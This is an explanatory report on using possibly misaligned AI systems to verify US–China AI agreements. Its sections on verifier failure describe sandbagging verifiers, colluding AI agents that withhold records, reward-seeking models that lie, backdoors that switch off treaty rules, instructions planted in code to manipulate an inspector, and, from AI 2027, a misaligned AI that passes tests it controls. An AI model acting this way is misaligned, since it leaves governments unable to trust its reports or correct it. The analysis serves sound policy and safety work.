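# Relying on possibly misaligned AI to monitor and verify international AI agreements

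## What does verifying an AI agreement involve?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Nuclear arms control has relied for decades on satellite counts of missile silos, exchanges of data and visits by foreign inspectors to military sites. An agreement on artificial intelligence would need something comparable. Suppose the United States and China promised to tell each other about their largest AI training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce a new model. Each would want to know that the other was declaring all of its runs and describing them truthfully.

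Several proposals give part of that checking to AI systems, mainly because there are more records than human inspectors could read. A verifier AI is an AI system that inspects or monitors a party to an agreement, or judges whether that party complies. The inspected state is the party whose compliance the AI checks, and the verifying state is the party that wants assurance of that compliance. In a mutual agreement, each state is both.

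### Why rivals want proof

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the premise that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Sometimes such restraint would not even add much safety. If a badly secured AI system could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, a country that secures its systems still faces that threat if its rival does not secure its own. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that holding back is rational only for a state with good enough grounds to think that something constrains the other side too.

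Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The pause hurt its competitive position, and OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

Verifying an AI agreement requires more than each side's reports on itself. The European Union, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which developers document what their systems can do, but the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, says that such self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. The need for oversight is greater between rival states, because a state that intends to cheat could falsify its own declaration.

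Outside checks carry risks too, and governments have negotiated over those risks before. Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections, which were also opportunities for espionage. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. Mark Daley, who retells the episode in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and strategy, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept and did not come from seismologists.

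Access that lets a state check whether an adversary is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley takes the general form of this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare.

### Why compute is the usual thing to count

Inspectors have a better chance of monitoring compute than finished AI models, which are files that satellites cannot detect. Compute means the amount of calculation and, loosely, the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which need a lot of power, cooling and networking and come from a concentrated supply chain.

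The quantity is easy to estimate. Multiply the number of chips (N) by the operations each chip can perform per second at its peak (p), by the fraction of that peak which the run achieves, called its utilisation (u), and by the length of the run in seconds (t):

C = N × p × u × t

A hypothetical training run that uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover it. An outsider could roughly estimate three of these four factors from chip purchases, product specifications and the calendar. Utilisation is harder to estimate, and Baker and colleagues list modelling it, along with the power draw that should accompany it, among the open research problems.

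Proposals that differ widely in ambition rely on this kind of counting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. Baker and colleagues consider many kinds of rules, but only for uses of compute that occupy thousands of chips for several months, which exempts smaller users.

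Compute is still harder to verify than missiles. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places AI data centres between the two. The building is visible, but the cluster inside may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who inspects the cluster closely enough to tell whether a training run stayed under a threshold may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

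Inspectors also cannot fix a weakness in the compute threshold itself. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a run that complies with the threshold may produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Baker and colleagues concede the general point that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations does not show that the rule addresses the danger.

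### Declared work, undeclared work and six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The first is to verify the uses of compute that a state has declared. Inspectors need to establish that the declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a certain result on a safety test. The second job is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. This means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

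For these jobs the paper proposes six layers of evidence, largely independent of one another:

1. On-chip security features. Functions built into the AI chips make them log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. No other layer gives so clear a view of what a chip has done, but the verifying state has to trust the chip's suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips.
2. Network taps. These devices copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips, so that analysts can look for discrepancies with the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing chips, while the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.
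3. Analog sensors. Power meters and similar instruments give an estimate of the total compute a site has used, and the declared work should add up to it. Recomputation, which means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether it gives the recorded result, tests whether the declaration is accurate.
4. Whistleblower programmes. Staff get a protected and narrowly defined channel for reporting violations. The idea needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are.
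5. Interviews of personnel. Inconsistent answers may expose a violation, unless the accomplices are good liars.
6. National intelligence. Each state's agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence, perhaps without any help from the other side. This is the most adversarial layer, and third parties have trouble checking what it turns up.

Satellite images and public information can supplement all six.

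Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, so a system with several layers would still work if one failed. But until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. The paper bases these judgments on published work and 18 expert interviews rather than trials, and it was published without formal peer review.

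The technical layers all require checking a secret without seeing it. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains how, in principle, one state can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other state the result. The other state can be certain that the right program ran on the right data, and learns nothing else. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's data or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone could separate the compliance signal from the secrets in a large data centre when the adversary is a nation-state.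 The list of unsolved problems in Baker and colleagues supports Daley's doubt, since a proof that works for one computation falls far short of a system that covers a whole cluster whose owner may want to defeat it.

### One training run, from declaration to finding

Daley also gives a concrete reference case, in which the United States and China agree that developers must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and that nobody may carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. Each side may train models as large as it likes, provided the other gets warning.

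National law in both countries requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives a narrow selection of those records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. When the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat asks for managed access, meaning an inspection within limits agreed beforehand. The parties also decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

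Daley does not claim the two governments want this. If the leading state believes a large enough lead would become permanent, warning its rival only weakens its position, and no monitoring technology will change that. He also leaves out the other countries that host relevant chips, whose cooperation a real regime would need.

Suppose the secretariat now uses verifier AIs, and a Chinese laboratory plans the run calculated above. Using 50,000 chips for 90 days, the run would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, exceeding the threshold of 10²⁶. For this run, China is the inspected state and the United States is the verifying state. The roles reverse when an American laboratory files.

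The declaration gives the site, the chips, the starting date and the expected total. A verifier AI could compare it with earlier declarations and the chip inventory, and flag any mismatches. A human clerk could do the same and easily check the result.

The volume of material grows once training starts, because chips, network taps and power meters produce records every day. The laboratory holds the code that supposedly generated those records, and someone has to establish that this code would produce the recorded traffic and the trained model. Reading the logs and code is an obvious task for an AI, but a hard one. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to show from network data that a cluster ran only the workload its owner claimed. Power readings allow a cruder check. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling (another invented figure), then 50,000 chips draw 75 megawatts.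 A reading of 105 megawatts would leave enough electricity for 20,000 undeclared chips.

Some agreements could require testing the model after the run ends, though Daley's case does not. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying it at scale. An AI could write the test questions, put them to the model and grade the answers.

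Meanwhile, someone must also look for undeclared runs. A verifier AI could scan satellite images of the whole country for new halls, cooling plant and power lines, and compare the results with records of chip shipments. The laboratory could also cheat without hiding a building, by dividing its run between two firms. Each would have 25,000 chips and perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, putting both below the threshold. Every building would be visible, so only similarities between the two firms' code, data or timing would reveal the scheme. Daley treats a hidden cluster as a problem of detection and a divided run as one of accounting and attribution, and the two require different skills in a verifier.

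Then the evidence conflicts. The meter shows 30 megawatts more than it should, and the operator says the extra chips serve chatbot customers. Satellite images show nothing new at the site, but a former employee has told the whistleblower office about a second project. A verifier AI could weigh all this and recommend closing the file or asking for managed access. If China refuses access, the refusal may itself count as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation already works on that presumption. The secretariat then issues a finding, and the two governments decide how to respond. An official can recheck a mismatched chip count in an afternoon, but governments act on the recommendation, which is much harder to recheck when it rests on an AI's reading of several million log entries.

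### How the verifier itself can go wrong

A clean report is a verifier's statement that it found no violation. Suppose the secretariat's AI issues one about the two firms with 25,000 chips each. Washington would receive the same report whether the firms had nothing to do with each other, they were sharing one run and the AI was not capable of noticing, or they were sharing one run and the AI was capable of noticing but left the connection out.

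A false alarm is a report of a violation that did not happen, as when the AI classifies the 20,000 chatbot chips as a secret training run. The United States might then wrongly accuse China, or press for access to a building that holds legitimate secrets. After a few false alarms, neither government would take the verifier very seriously.

Either kind of wrong report can come from plain error or from misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that differ from those its developers and users intended, and it need not be hostile to anyone. A verifier whose training rewarded reports that looked thorough to its graders might keep producing such reports whether or not it had found what mattered. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that current methods produce something of this sort. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds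 the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarizes the case he made in his 2026 lectures that today's training yields models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Tampering is a separate fault. If Chinese engineers had secretly altered the verifier to overlook divided runs, it would be doing what they intended, and the report would look no different.

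Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, which for a verifier means missing violations it could have found. For example, the secretariat's AI might identify the divided runs in every practice exercise but deliberately ignore a real one. Users can measure an incapable verifier's error rate and allow for it, but a sandbagging verifier's measured error rate may be no guide to how it will handle a real violation.

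AI systems collude when they cooperate with one another against the interests of the people relying on them. The Chinese laboratory may well use AI agents to manage its cluster. If those agents withheld the records that would reveal a run's true purpose, and the verifier AI did not request them, the run could be approved under a false description without any official in Beijing having ordered it. Ordinary cheating in arms control is directed by a government, but in this case both governments could be acting in good faith and still be wrong about what the chips were doing.

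### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have no binding agreement that limits AI training or requires anyone to declare it. They do have a channel for talks, most of it recent. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an earlier attempt, a single round of talks in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and foreign-ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

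Talks between the US and China resumed in September 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry on a first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The American and Chinese texts, both printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), hardly differ except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

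The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and most communication was through direct contact between senior officials. The channel's purpose was also unclear. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

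After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in the week of the Shenzhen talks his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings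 Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in an AFP preview of the Shenzhen talks published by The Straits Times.

Researchers are preparing for one anyway, or at least for something smaller. IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on international cooperation over AI risks, published the closest thing to a shared expert view. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of twelve with both Chinese and Western members, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They would begin by turning broad governance goals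 into concrete claims that can be checked. They sort the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. Like Baker and colleagues, they find that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They also discuss who develops the mechanisms and how the two countries could pursue research and development that both sides trust. They think that arrangements both governments could accept need more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

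## Why might rival states want an AI to do the inspecting?

To check that a Chinese training run matches its declaration, an inspector has to read the code behind it, which is among the most valuable things the laboratory owns. An American engineer who read the code would still know how it worked after she went home, even if she had signed a confidentiality agreement. An AI could read the same code and report whether the run matched its declaration, without retaining anything else.

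The two reasons for wanting an AI to inspect are secrecy and the volume of records. A government can hire more inspectors to handle more records, but this makes secrecy harder to maintain because more people will remember what they saw.

### An inspector that forgets

Baker and colleagues compare using a fixed program, a human auditor and an AI auditor to test a rival's secret models, data and code.

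In a fixed program, every step of the analysis is written in advance. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a scheme in which a developer loads a model into protected hardware, an auditor loads the test questions and the code that runs them, and the hardware certifies the result for a public registry. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to trust the other with its secrets. But whoever writes a fixed program must foresee how a laboratory might cheat, and the program cannot investigate a file that nobody expected.

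A human auditor can follow up, but each new test depends on the results of the last, so the auditor learns secrets along the way. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information auditors receive, possibly to as little as a yes or no. They also mention the more drastic option of physically isolating volunteer auditors.

An AI auditor could design new tests as it went, like a human inspector, and its operators could then wipe its memory, keeping only the agreed output. This is practical partly because a language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so whatever it reads sits in temporary memory and saved files rather than in the model itself. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls the required property statelessness. It prevents private data from leaking after a session ends and prevents the model from treating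 a party differently because of something it read earlier. The paper also points out that the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to guarantee statelessness. Operators would have to isolate the machine and cut its power between sessions, which is expensive.

Wiping the verifier's memory can also make it miss violations. If two firms secretly divide one run between them, and operators wipe the verifier after it reads the first firm's code, it cannot notice that the second firm's code is nearly the same. The parties would have to let it read both before wiping it, or let it keep a summary of the first firm's code. Either choice gives up a little secrecy for a chance of catching the scheme.

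### More material than people could read

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that trusted AI models could sort through large amounts of data, such as video from cameras inside data centres, and flag possible violations. They think this would help protect privacy and add to the supply of labour.

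The Chinese operator said the 20,000 extra chips were serving chatbot customers. Scher and Thiergart cite a speed of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for 16 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 1.25 million tokens a second, or roughly 900,000 words. A person reads about four words a second, so keeping up with the output would take more than 200,000 people reading around the clock.

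Scher and Thiergart propose using a small AI model called an inference classifier for this job. The verifying state builds it, and the inspected state must run it on every input and output of its deployed AI systems. The classifier can send back only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee would use computers with no outside connection to review whatever the classifier flags. This would probably cost less than a tenth as much as running the AI systems themselves.

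The two sides have to trust different things. Scher and Thiergart would hide both the classifier's workings and its verdicts from the inspected state, to make the classifier harder to evade. China would therefore be running all its customers' conversations through a foreign program it could not read, with only the narrow reply channel for protection. The United States would have to be sure that every query passed through the classifier, which Scher and Thiergart consider a major hurdle. Writing the rule is another hurdle. A ban on all questions about cybersecurity is easier to apply than a ban on questions that serve offensive hacking.

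The classifier would not need to be very accurate. Serious violations usually take many queries, and finding one is enough. If a classifier catches a fraction q of forbidden queries and a violation takes n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a classifier has a 1 per cent chance (q) of catching each prohibited query, the chance that it catches at least one in 1,000 (n) is above 99.99 per cent. But the formula assumes that each miss is independent. A classifier that always misreads one kind of query would miss all 1,000 if they were of that kind, and so would one that was sandbagging.

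The same formula weakens the argument from volume, because people can also check a sample. Reading one exchange in every hundred would still take more than 2,000 people, but a large agency could staff a thinner sample. Those people would, however, read and remember private conversations in a rival country. Volume is therefore a stronger reason to use AI when the material is also secret.

### AIs that refuse to help with a violation

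Another proposal would build the safeguard into the AI systems a cheating state would want to use. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI may one day do a large share of research and engineering, including research into how to get around a treaty. They suggest that countries agree on a behaviour specification (the document that sets out how a developer wants its models to act) that includes a rule against breaking international agreements. A Chinese model would then refuse if a Chinese official asked it to plan a divided run.

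Baker and colleagues suggest that automated engineers could also try to report the violation. Whistleblowing and interviews work because many people take part in building a large model. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. As AI takes over more of that work, there will be fewer human witnesses, and reports from automated engineers would partly make up for that loss.

Under this design, the verifying state has to trust that its rival trained the rule into its models and left it there, even though a developer could train in a secret password that switches the rule off, or remove the rule with further training. To check, inspectors would have to rerun parts of the training and confirm that the resulting model was the one in use. The rule is also harder to teach than a ban on making biological weapons, because the terms of an agreement change over time. Governments also may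 not want models that put a treaty ahead of the national interest.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take "1–100? years" to develop. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their paper still describes behaviour specifications as "far from reliable" and notes that no defence stops a determined attacker who holds a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart recommend trying it anyway because it could be cheap. It would hinder careless violators but give the other side little assurance about a government that had decided to cheat.

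### Where the inspector would run and who would guard it

An AI inspector that reads secrets has to run on somebody's computers. If China or the United States owns them, the other may suspect that the owner's engineers altered the verdict or copied the code.

Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with two rings of security. The verifying state supplies, guards and operates the chips so that it can believe the results. The inspected state controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. It can search staff for storage devices, watch what appears on their screens and enclose the room in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Declared models, data and code go in, and only a small amount of information comes out, such as a finding on compliance. Each state relies mostly on its own guards. Someone could still bribe a guard, but a laboratory already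 runs that risk in its own data centres.

A trusted cluster could host a fixed program, a human auditor or an AI. Baker and colleagues think AI auditors may become feasible, but they find it unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough, and they expect logistical and cybersecurity problems in deploying them. Their detailed protocols conservatively assume that neither human nor AI auditors will be available.

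Scher and Thiergart propose that the two countries jointly design an AI system, the "Evaluations Bot", to test each country's models in a data centre they both trust. The bot could try one line of attack after another, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. It would examine a secret model and report only a result that reveals nothing sensitive. Both countries would trust the bot because they had helped design it and could therefore believe that it was competent and had no hidden function for leaking secrets. This assumes that joint design is enough to establish both points.

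The bot is an example of what Scher and Thiergart call AI-powered zero-knowledge work, in which an AI handles sensitive data and releases only a harmless final result. In November 2024 they thought this could take one to four years to develop. They worried that models capable enough for a task might not be trustworthy enough to do it, and said models would have to get better at resisting jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its rules. MIRI's 2026 summary still says only that AI could do such work given the right capabilities and supporting software.

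Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, give the idea its most general form. Several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to learn the result of an agreed function,

y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

without showing one another the data. The textbook example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers solved that problem decades ago. Shumailov and colleagues would hand both numbers to an AI model that the millionaires had agreed on. They would also agree on the prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers of limited size) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second").

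The AI is useful when nobody can write F down as mathematics, as with the question of whether code does what a declaration describes. The two millionaires don't need it, because their F only compares two numbers. In the treaty case, x₁ might be the Chinese laboratory's code, x₂ a confidential American list of suspicious patterns, and y the verdict. China would keep its code secret, and the United States would not have to reveal what it was looking for.

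An AI inspector offers a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof, which depends on mathematical assumptions that specialists have studied for years. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector's correctness depends on the model being capable and trustworthy, and that privacy depends on the environment around it. They assume that someone has vetted the model for backdoors. They also describe a dilemma over which model to use. The parties can confirm exactly which model is running only if its weights are open to both of them, but a laboratory with a copy of the inspector could then rewrite its own code until the copy answered "compliant".

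### Reading a rival's training code

Sealed hardware might let the parties do without some of the guards. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program while preventing even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. It can also issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish integrity, meaning that nobody tampered with the computation, from confidentiality, meaning that outsiders see only what the program releases. Neither property ensures that the program works well, so a certificate can prove that an AI inspector produced a given output but not that its judgement was sound.

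*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models inside such hardware. According to its comparison of methods, a generative model alone can do the task but does not keep the inputs confidential or give tamper-resistant evidence of what it did. The proposed system adds components that do both. It is also meant to let several verifiers check the same computation, which would suit an agreement with more than two parties.

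Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, goes through the procedure in detail. Rowstron, of the British research agency ARIA, wanted a way to check whether private code does what a scientific paper claims, but much of the procedure would carry over to a treaty. Suppose that the United States and China agree on one question about the declared run: does this code carry out the training that the declaration describes? The verifier AI may output only "compliant", "not compliant" or "human inspection needed". Adapted from Rowstron's design, the inspection would go as follows:

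1. The laboratory computes a hash of every file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the complete list. It cannot swap files later without the verifier noticing.
2. The verifier AI starts up inside the sealed hardware, which certifies what software it has loaded. Both states compare the certificate with the version they approved.
3. The verifier asks to list, search and open files on the laboratory's computers. Rowstron suggests a limit of, for example, 50 requests per question. Each request and each reply goes into a running hash, so neither side can later rewrite the history of the inspection.
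4. The verifier reaches a verdict, and a simple filter blocks any output except the three permitted ones.
5. The United States receives the signed verdict without an explanation. The laboratory receives an encrypted record of the verifier's reasoning, which only the laboratory can unlock. The verifier's memory disappears when the session ends.

Rowstron tried a prototype on 21 published computer science papers, treating their public code as if it were private and checking five properties of each. He reports that the system could tell the right code from deliberately mismatched code. This is encouraging, but the papers' code was presumably not written to deceive an AI inspector, and a state hiding a violation would try hard to deceive one.

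Rowstron emphasises that the results also depend heavily on the model. A small open model can run entirely inside the sealed hardware. For harder reasoning, his design can send parts of the code to a leading commercial model such as GPT or Gemini, but this requires trusting the company that runs it. China would be very unlikely to send its training code to an American company, so for now it would have to accept the smaller, weaker model. Rowstron expects newer chips to allow leading models to run inside the sealed hardware as well.

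#### What leaks through three permitted answers

Rowstron puts an upper limit on the information that can escape. If the verifying side asks K questions and each has A possible answers, the leak is at most

K × log₂(A) bits

His design has four possible answers (true, false, unsure and error) and allows about 40 questions, which gives 80 bits. The treaty version has three answers, so one verdict carries less than 1.6 bits, and a verdict every day for the whole 90-day run would carry about 143 bits. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, come to about 6.5 trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model through these verdicts.

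A few bits can still be valuable, however. If the United States could choose its own questions, it could estimate the size of the Chinese model by asking whether it had more than a trillion parameters, then halving the remaining range with each question. If the size lay between 100 billion and 10 trillion, nine questions would find it to within about 1 per cent. Rowstron's limit also applies to each session separately. He considers a 256-bit secret key safe from an 80-bit leak, but four sessions would allow 320 bits. So the agreement would have to fix the questions in advance and cap their total number across all inspections.

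The time the system takes to answer also leaks information, since a long inspection suggests large or complicated code. Rowstron mentions that the system could always reply after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, but he did not build this.

The answer "human inspection needed" reveals the most. The United States learns from it that something in the code is unusual, and an inspector may then read that code and remember it. Without this answer, the AI would have to guess whenever it was unsure, but a very cautious AI could give it often enough to send inspectors into Chinese laboratories every month. The two governments would probably want to limit the number of visits, and could end up haggling over three or seven a year, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

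#### What the verdict cannot establish

The verifier has to read whatever the laboratory wrote, including text meant to manipulate it. Rowstron's example is an instruction, hidden in the code, to ignore errors. He sees no way to screen out all such text without spoiling the inspection, so he relies on deterrence, because the record would preserve the planted instruction as evidence. But only the inspected side can unlock the record. A court might force a company to open it, but no court could force China to, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a breach.

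A verdict of "compliant" also covers only the files that the laboratory supplied. The hashes show that nobody changed those files during the inspection, but it takes other evidence, such as recomputation or network taps, to show that the 50,000 chips ran them.

Rivals may also distrust the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind, and they expect current AI chips to be hackable too. The certificates in Rowstron's design depend on the chip's manufacturer, and the products he names all come from American companies. Huawei has announced its own version, but Washington would be as reluctant to trust it as Beijing would be to trust the American ones. Such rivals may still need guards around a trusted cluster for some time, with sealed hardware as additional protection.

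### What better analysis gives away

Some monitoring needs neither access to the laboratory nor the inspected state's consent. When an AI searches satellite images for new data centres, the verifying state has to trust only its own analysts, who can check any image the AI flags. But Baker and colleagues point out that a state could hide a data centre underground or underwater. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards, and suggest having drones from several countries follow the shipments.

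In an article for War on the Rocks, Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis let states monitor more with less intrusion. But he objects that the same analysis lets inspectors learn more from whatever the inspected state discloses. A series of narrow compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of when chips are available may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst who combines these with power use, satellite images, job advertisements, publications and chip shipments could estimate when the next model will appear. The inspected state also has to consider what a better AI might infer from the same stored data years later.

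Memory wiping does not help with this, because it erases what the verifier AI read in the laboratory but leaves the verdicts in Washington, where other AI systems can analyse them. Scher and Thiergart describe a technique that shows how this could happen. Inspectors could get temporary access to a data centre's code, learn which patterns of power use go with which kinds of work, and then monitor the site from outside without seeing the code. This is a sensible way to reduce intrusion, but the same knowledge might also help American intelligence interpret power readings from Chinese sites that the agreement does not cover.

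Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. If the parties restrict the data to protect secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

He responds with a design requirement he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust inspectors to ignore what they did not come for. Fixed answers and memory wiping would help meet this requirement. Baker and colleagues suggest another measure that would help, which is that an inspected state that knows what tests to expect could check the content of what leaves the cluster as well as the amount. Daley's doubt about doing this in a large data centre still applies.

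Reporting less often would also help. If the United States received one verdict each quarter, on a fixed date and covering all of a laboratory's runs, it would learn little about the timing of the laboratory's work. But the declared run lasts 90 days, so it could end before the first report arrived, too late for the advance warning the agreement was meant to provide.

Governments have sometimes judged such leaks worth the risk. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker choose targets. They consider the location and ownership of AI chips less sensitive than what the chips are computing. If they are right, states could disclose their data centres fairly openly and use the restricted AI inspector only for code and models. Daley's objection would then apply most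 strongly to continuous feeds of power and network data, which are also needed to catch an undeclared run in progress.

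## What could a misaligned verifier do to an agreement?

The secretariat's verifier AI examines two Chinese firms with 25,000 chips each and issues a clean report. A year later, an engineer defects with documents proving that the firms were sharing one training run. The US government now knows the report was wrong but not why, and the right response depends on the reason.

### Error, sabotage or the verifier's own aims

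The AI may simply have made a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, mention that AI models fail unpredictably by making things up and by performing worse on material unlike their training data. Two firms disguising a shared run would produce that kind of unfamiliar material.

The state that built the verifier may have sabotaged it. A Chinese builder would want it to overlook Chinese violations, while an American builder would be more tempted to have it exaggerate them or send secrets back. Others could also sabotage the verifier without the government's knowledge, and the government could then deny it in good faith. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes how a few executives and security staff could make an AI secretly loyal to them while it still claimed to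 obey the company and the state.

The verifier may also have passed the run because of aims of its own, which nobody gave it on purpose.

If the verifier made an honest mistake, the two governments could retrain it and recheck its old reports. Sabotage would breach the agreement, arguably more seriously than the hidden run did. If the verifier had aims of its own, both governments ought to stop relying on it and closely examine any related models in their own laboratories.

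Washington may be unable to tell these cases apart. The verifier's builder will call the failure an honest mistake and, if nobody believes that, can blame the model's misalignment. The best evidence of the cause would be the verifier's weights and training records, which the builder may have ordinary reasons to keep secret.

Full access might not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, contrast this problem with verifying the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Moscow had two missiles that looked identical from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, and trained experts could check the measurement against an objective standard. No instrument gives a comparable reading of an AI's aims. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens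 inside a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz think it is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. They imagine a nuclear command system whose model ignores an ally in its actual reasoning and moves towards recommending a first strike. An investigator who read the logs would still find every authentication and every confirmation from the ally in order.

In one scene of *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China that its leading AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then supply tests designed by their own AI for China to run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run the tests, and its leading AI passes. The Americans ask how long the leading AI has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the talks go nowhere. Kokotajlo and colleagues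 add that lie detectors for human officials would not help, because China would not trust American detectors and Chinese AIs might have rigged the Chinese ones.

Sabotage might become apparent over many years, because it should keep favouring the builder, whereas accidental errors should hurt both states about equally. But serious violations are rare, and an agreement might not survive enough of them for anyone to see the pattern.

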